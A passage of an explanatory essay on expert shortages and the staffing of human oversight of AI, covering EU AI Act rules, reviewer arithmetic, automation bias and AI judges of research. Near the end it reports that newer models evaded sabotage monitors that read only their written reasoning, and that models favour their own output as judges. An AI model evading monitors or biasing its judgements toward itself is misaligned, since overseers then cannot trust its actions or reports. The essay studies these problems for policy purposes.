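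The less experienced doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial does not cover people who learn with AI from the start. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Kay Wu (2026) calls the danger for them "never-skilling". Trainees who see the software's answer first may never learn to recognise disease unaided, so they may not notice when the software is wrong. Wu suggests that trainees interpret each scan before seeing the AI's answer, then compare the two. This preserves the practice but gives up some of the time AI would have saved.

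### Faster learning, simulation and a smaller need for experts

AI may also help people learn faster, as it did for the customer service agents described earlier. Suppose it cuts training in the example from ten years to seven and experts retire at the same age as before. Each then works as an expert for 28 years instead of 25, so 280 beginners a year sustain 7,840 experts. That recovers just over a quarter of the loss. More importantly, a field can correct a shortage three years sooner, and cheaper training may persuade employers to take on more beginners. Evidence for faster learning in expert work is mixed. In a study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster after AI arrived, but weaker ones did not.

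Simulation could replace some of the practice that beginners used to get from routine work. Wu expects AI to find patterns in a trainee's mistakes and create practice cases based on them. *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a study in which AI tracked the conditions trainee radiologists saw each day so that teachers could supply the kinds of cases they had not seen. This tracking does not measure how well trainees diagnose those conditions.

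Simulation also does not settle who pays for training. In the earlier example, a simulator that took up none of the expert's time would save the employer $20,000 a year, but the beginner would no longer do $15,000 of useful work. Training would still cost $50,000 a year. Simulation would help most if students used it before they took a paid job, which would move the cost to students and universities.

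A more basic objection is that the field may not need 10,000 experts. Output per expert would have to rise by only 11% over twenty years for 8,990 people to do the same work, and by 43% in the long run for 7,000 to do it. If it rose by 1.9% a year over the twenty years, the target rate for England's health service, 8,990 experts could do 31% more work than 10,000 do now. There would then be a shortage only if demand grew by more than about 1.4% a year. Demand for complex scans in Britain has been growing far faster than that. In written translation, by contrast, the need for experts may be falling in line with the intake.

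Nobody can be sure ten years ahead whether a field is training too many experts or too few, but training too few takes longer to correct. A field that trains too many can cut its intake the next year, though the surplus experts will earn less, while one that trains too few has to wait ten years for the first extra experts.

### Whom the resulting shortage protects

This kind of shortage does not help the 120 people a year employers did not hire. By the time it appears, they have spent ten years in other work and would have to start training from the beginning. The 280 who were hired face less competition, and their pay should rise if AI still cannot do the expert work.

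The advantage experts gain from a shortage may not last, because employers short of experts have the strongest reason to automate expert tasks or let people with less training do them, as happened when nurse practitioners took on some of physicians' work. Experts already close to retirement when the shortage appears gain most. Someone who has just qualified at 32 has perhaps 25 years left to work, and in that time tools may become able to do the rest of the job.

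## What this means for staffing the human oversight of AI

Human oversight means that people monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system, and have the competence and authority to do so. Many of these people come from the occupations described above. Radiologists correct draft reports, senior developers review AI-written code, and security analysts investigate alerts that an AI agent passes on. Auditors examine whether a system and the organisation using it follow the rules, and safety researchers at AI companies test how new models behave. Nearly all of this work requires experienced people, whom employers already struggle to hire.

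Unlike other work, overseeing AI involves an amount of checking that grows with the machines' output. That output can double in a year, which is faster than the number of experienced people can grow.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education, hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended, requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

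The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers are otherwise largely free to organise their own resources. The article does not set a number of overseers, a minimum time per decision or a limit on how many decisions one person may check.

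According to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, the Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A recital in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the two may work for different organisations and that one may be the system's operator.

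If two checkers each wrongly accept 10% of false matches and work independently, only 1% of false matches get past both. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and tends to agree, or if the same resemblance misleads them both, the figure could be close to 10%. The second check also doubles the labour. With 500 matches a day and six minutes per check, it raises the daily work from 50 hours to 100, which takes about 17 people instead of eight if each spends six hours a day checking.

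The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so the Act's only numerical staffing requirement may not bind the organisations that most need it.

These duties do not apply yet. Systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the technical standards companies need were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

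The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a related duty, so organisations now have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that significantly changing a system's design after the relevant date triggers the full requirements. Systems already on the market by then can otherwise largely avoid them, so some may run for years with no legal duty to staff their oversight.

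Many of the overseers described earlier fall outside these rules. A coding assistant or an agent that sorts security alerts is not normally a high-risk system, so the employer decides how much of its work people check. Even where the rules will apply, employers can satisfy them on paper. Many just point to an organisation chart, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *EU AI Act human oversight* adds that authority is the element most often missing, because overseers do not really have it if their managers treat every override as an exception.

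### How many reviewers a large system needs

Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day, such as answering customers, approving refunds or changing code. People review 1% of them and spend three minutes on each. That is 10,000 reviews, or 500 hours of work. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day completes 120 reviews, so the company needs about 83 reviewers. In general, for *A* actions a day, a reviewed share *r*, *m* minutes per review and *h* hours of reviewing per person:

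reviewers = *A* × *r* × *m* / (60 × *h*)

That is the number working on any one day. If the system runs all year and each reviewer works 220 days, the company must employ about 138 people.

The number of reviewers grows in step with the volume. If the volume doubles and the staff does not, the reviewed share halves.

| Actions a day | Share that 83 reviewers can check | Reviewers needed to check 1% |
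|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 83 |
| 2 million | 0.5% | 167 |
| 4 million | 0.25% | 333 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 833 |

Hiring at an ordinary pace barely helps. If the volume doubles every year and the company adds 10% more reviewers each year, the share they review falls from 1% to about 0.17% in three years.

Reviewing a random 1% of actions is a reasonable way to discover a recurring fault but a very poor way to stop a single disastrous action. Suppose 100 of the million daily actions are harmful. Reviewers will see one of them a day on average, so they will prevent almost none of the harm directly. But if all 100 come from the same fault, the first day's sample has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a week's samples almost certainly will.

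### Why reviewers miss mistakes

The calculation assumes that a reviewer who looks at a mistake will notice it, but experiments on automation bias give reasons to doubt this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

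Experience helped, but not enough to make the check reliable. The radiologists knew they were in an experiment and had no queue of patients waiting. The study had only five very experienced readers, so the 45% figure is imprecise, though the drop is too large to be due to chance.

Rare mistakes are harder to notice than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a more capable system is harder to supervise, because people come to trust its accuracy and stop noticing its failures. It criticizes Article 14 of the Act for not seriously addressing this problem.

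Better systems are still safer overall. If Wolfe's figures hold, reviewers who check everything let through mistakes in 3.5% of cases when the system is wrong half the time, but in only 0.3% when it is wrong 1% of the time, although they miss a larger share of the mistakes. With the better system, reviewers also prevent mistakes in only 0.7% of cases, down from 46.5%, which makes them an obvious target for a manager looking for savings.

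Hurrying also makes people miss more. In a pilot study by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), five radiologists read abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. They made major misses in about 10% of cases at normal speed and about 27% at double speed.

Whether a company should tell its reviewers to hurry depends on what happens to the cases nobody reviews. Suppose 1% of actions are wrong and reviewers miss mistakes at the same rates as the radiologists. At normal speed they check 10,000 actions containing 100 mistakes and catch 90. At double speed they check 20,000 containing 200 and catch 146. If unreviewed actions go ahead anyway, the hurried team does more good. But if each review is an approval that someone relies on, such as a radiologist's signature, hurrying raises the number of approved mistakes from 10 to 54. A rule that counts only completed reviews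 rewards hurrying in both situations.

### Whether scarcity keeps overseers valued

If shortages protect workers, people who oversee AI should have some of the safest jobs in the economy. If a company has 83 reviewers checking 1% of its system's actions and wants to check 5%, it would need 417 reviewers at their current pace. Output per reviewer could therefore rise fivefold before any of them became surplus. Tools that help reviewers work faster would then raise the share of actions reviewed without eliminating any jobs.

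That protection exists only if the company would pay for the extra reviews. A manager who is content to have 1% of cases reviewed has no backlog, just as unread security alerts do not create a vacancy unless there is a budget for the job. European law does not set a share of cases that must be reviewed, so it gives companies little reason to review more. Scarce reviewers could in theory refuse to rush approvals, but evidence from hospitals and interpreting companies suggests that managers usually decide how fast people work.

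The view that shortages invite automation fits routine checking better. At $60 an hour, a three-minute review costs $3, so having people review all of the million actions would cost $3 million a day and take 8,333 reviewers. An AI monitor that charged one cent per action would cover them all for $10,000. At that price difference, companies will buy the monitor even if reviewers are easy to find. A shortage adds to the pressure, because a company that cannot find reviewers has to choose between the monitor and no check at all.

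Scarcity matters more in work that only a few hundred or a few thousand people can do. Anthropic gives the slow pace of human researchers as one reason for automating part of its safety research. Its agents, built on its Claude Opus 4.8 model, each try to correct one known failure in a smaller model, such as deception or flattery. An agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains the small model for about 30 minutes, checks its score on safety tests and tries again. The agents reduced all ten failures they worked on, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

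Anthropic chose these tasks partly because a test can show whether a correction works, so no one has to judge it by eye. It cites Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers are more dangerous where success is hard to judge, because mistakes can get past human supervisors. Even for these easier tasks, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that the tests only approximate real misbehaviour and that the researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

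Demand and the tasks left to people best explain which overseers keep their jobs. Where payment depends on a doctor's signature, as in American radiology, hospitals need an overseer however many radiologists there are. Where no such rule exists, people will keep doing the checks that machines do badly, and the number of jobs will depend on how much of this work companies and regulators are willing to pay for. The important empirical question is how good AI is at judging difficult work.

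### How well AI judges difficult work

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weak ones. This kind of oversight is hard because nobody can check the answer against a known result. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored each from one to five. For each research question, four of them scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

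The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. It uses only scores the expert felt strongly confident about, and the two scores in each pair differ by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the experts in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure by giving each proposal a score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, then checking whether the higher score went to the proposal the experts preferred. A stricter method, which uses only proposal pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. People did better than Fable 5 by either method. Fable 5's result has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so it may be little better than a coin toss.

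Other models did worse. In the full paper, Baig and colleagues report scores from about 41% to 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite leading on general tests of AI agents. Almost every model's score was close enough to 50% for luck to explain the difference, so general progress in AI has not yet carried over to this task.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it. That may be a correctable bias rather than a lack of judgement, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. One reader of *TASTE*'s announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

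The human results are less reassuring than the 77% makes them seem. Before the discussions, experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Discussion and the filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%, and requiring a clear difference in scores accounts for most of the remaining rise to 77%. Some of the early disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. For close decisions, then, a single hurried expert may be a weak overseer too, and having several experts discuss them takes much more of the scarcest people's time.

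Results also vary with the kind of judgement. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests the design of experiments, the best model beat the human experts. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task from Epoch's own work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, and an AI judge with that bias would be a poor check on another copy of itself.

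Over the next few years, AI will most likely take over checks that have a clear right answer, while people keep those that depend on judgement. That would protect senior safety researchers and experienced clinicians. It would do little to protect the reviewers who confirm routine decisions, and future senior overseers would otherwise learn in those jobs.

### What the remedies would cost

Suppose the system described earlier grows from one million actions a day to two million, and the company still has 83 reviewers. The table compares ways to respond, assuming reviewing costs $60 an hour, an AI monitor costs one cent per action, new reviewers need 500 hours of paid training, and each action is worth 10 cents more to customers than it costs.

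| Response | Extra cost | Share that people review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 0.5% | People check half as large a share |
| Hire 83 more reviewers to meet a required 1% | $30,000 a day | 1% | There may be no one qualified to hire |
| Train those 83 reviewers first | $2.5 million once, then $30,000 a day | 1% after training | Short training cannot replace years of experience |
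| Raise reviewers' pay by 20% | $6,000 a day for current staff | 0.5% until recruits arrive | It may take people from other scarce jobs |
| Use an AI monitor to choose the cases | $20,000 a day | 0.5%, mostly suspicious cases | People rarely see what the monitor misses |
| Limit the system to a million actions | $100,000 a day in lost value | 1% | Competitors may not do the same |

Other industries already have minimum staffing rules. American regulations require a nuclear plant with one running reactor to have at least two licensed senior operators and two other licensed operators on every shift. California allows hospitals no more than five patients per nurse on general medical and surgical wards, and two in intensive care. American air traffic controllers may normally work no more than ten hours in a row, which protects their concentration but does not set how many must be on duty.

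The nursing rule is the best model for AI because the number of nurses rises with the number of patients. A nuclear crew stays the same size however much electricity the plant produces, so a similar rule for AI would let the share of actions reviewed shrink as volume grew. In the example, the ratio would be one reviewer for every 12,000 actions. The rule would also need a minimum time per review, or the company could meet it with reviewers who approve everything.

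A rule that requires people to review a minimum share of AI actions can raise or lower the number of reviewers. If the AI itself costs one cent per action, reviewing 1% by hand brings the total to four cents, and reviewing 2% brings it to seven. If the company passes the increase on to customers and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy 24% fewer actions and the company needs about 126 reviewers instead of 83. If the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 57% fewer and the company needs only 72. In both cases people check a larger share of the remaining actions, so the rule improves safety even where it does not create jobs.

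In a severe shortage, a strict staffing ratio limits the volume of work. A hospital that cannot find enough nurses has to close beds or pay for temporary staff. Governments often relax such rules under pressure, as with the exception for police and border agencies, so a ratio is least reliable when overseers are hardest to find.

Teaching reviewers how a particular system fails is fairly cheap. In the example, it costs about as much as 83 days of reviewing. Teaching them the subject itself costs much more. A reviewer of medical advice needs to know medicine, and where training takes ten years, the delay calculated in the previous section also applies to overseers. Practitioners in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also stress that overseers need the wisdom to know when to question a decision, which a short course is unlikely to provide.

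A company can keep reviewers alert by planting mistakes among the real cases, as airports do with false images of weapons in baggage scanners. If 5% of the reviews are planted, each reviewer sees about six a day. The 500 planted cases a day take 25 hours to review, which is the work of about four people. Planting also makes mistakes more common, which counters reviewers' tendency to miss rare ones.

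Planted mistakes would test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well people oversee a system. A company with an organisation chart and a training certificate could pass a cheap checklist while its reviewers missed most mistakes. For high-volume systems, reviewing about 200 planted mistakes takes only ten hours and would show a team's detection rate to within five percentage points if the rate is around 85%. Inventing realistic mistakes takes longer, and it may be impossible to know what rare disasters would look like.

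Freeman's estimates suggest that a 20% raise could eventually bring 40% to 70% more people into a profession. Most of that effect would take years, because the estimates describe people choosing a career. In the short run, higher pay mainly moves experienced people between employers. A hospital that pays radiologists more to audit AI has fewer of them to treat patients, and a software firm that turns its best developers into full-time reviewers has fewer people designing software.

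How companies pay reviewers matters as well as how much. Like post-editors, reviewers who are paid a fixed amount per case earn less when they take more care. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, although a daily quota can bring it back. Reviewers paid by the hour complete fewer cases, but the extra care is worth it wherever people rely on each approval.

Using AI to choose which cases people review is probably the cheapest way to use scarce reviewers well. In the earlier example, 100 of a million daily actions are harmful, and reviewing a random 1% finds about one a day. Suppose a monitor instead picks out the 9,000 most suspicious actions, which include 80 of the harmful ones. The same reviewers can then look at 80 harmful actions a day and still have time for 1,000 random cases.

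The other 20 are hard to find. A random daily sample of 1,000 from the remaining 991,000 actions would include one of them only about once every 50 days, so the company would hardly notice if the monitor got worse. Reviewers who see mostly what the monitor selects may also come to believe that it misses nothing. Planted mistakes help here too, as long as someone other than the monitor's makers designs them.

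Newer AI systems may also be harder to monitor. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-6.2, which report that the new models were generally harder to monitor than earlier ones in ordinary tests. In some sabotage tests, they evaded monitors more often than earlier models did when the monitors read only the model's written reasoning, but they rarely evaded monitors that saw the full record of what the model did. Companies can therefore improve detection by giving monitors more to read, which costs more per action but still far less than having people read it.

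Limiting the volume of AI work keeps the reviewed share at 1% without hiring anyone, but in the example it costs more than three times as much as doubling the staff, so a company that could hire competent reviewers would prefer to do that. A limit makes sense when there are too few qualified people, or when a single unreviewed action could cause a disaster. An action with a one in a million chance of causing $10 billion of damage has an expected cost of $10,000, which no ordinary saving can justify.

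A single company has little reason to impose such a limit on itself, because customers can go elsewhere. Training beginners poses a similar problem, since each employer benefits if others pay for it. According to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter about a version of this problem, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives.

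OpenAI warns, in documents that ptd quotes, that models able to help with AI research could speed up progress "faster than safeguards or human oversight can adapt". The letter asks for tools to set the pace but does not propose a particular limit. Developing the tools early would matter even if governments never used them, because a limit can take effect within days, while a government that notices a shortage of expert overseers may have to wait ten years for new ones to qualify.
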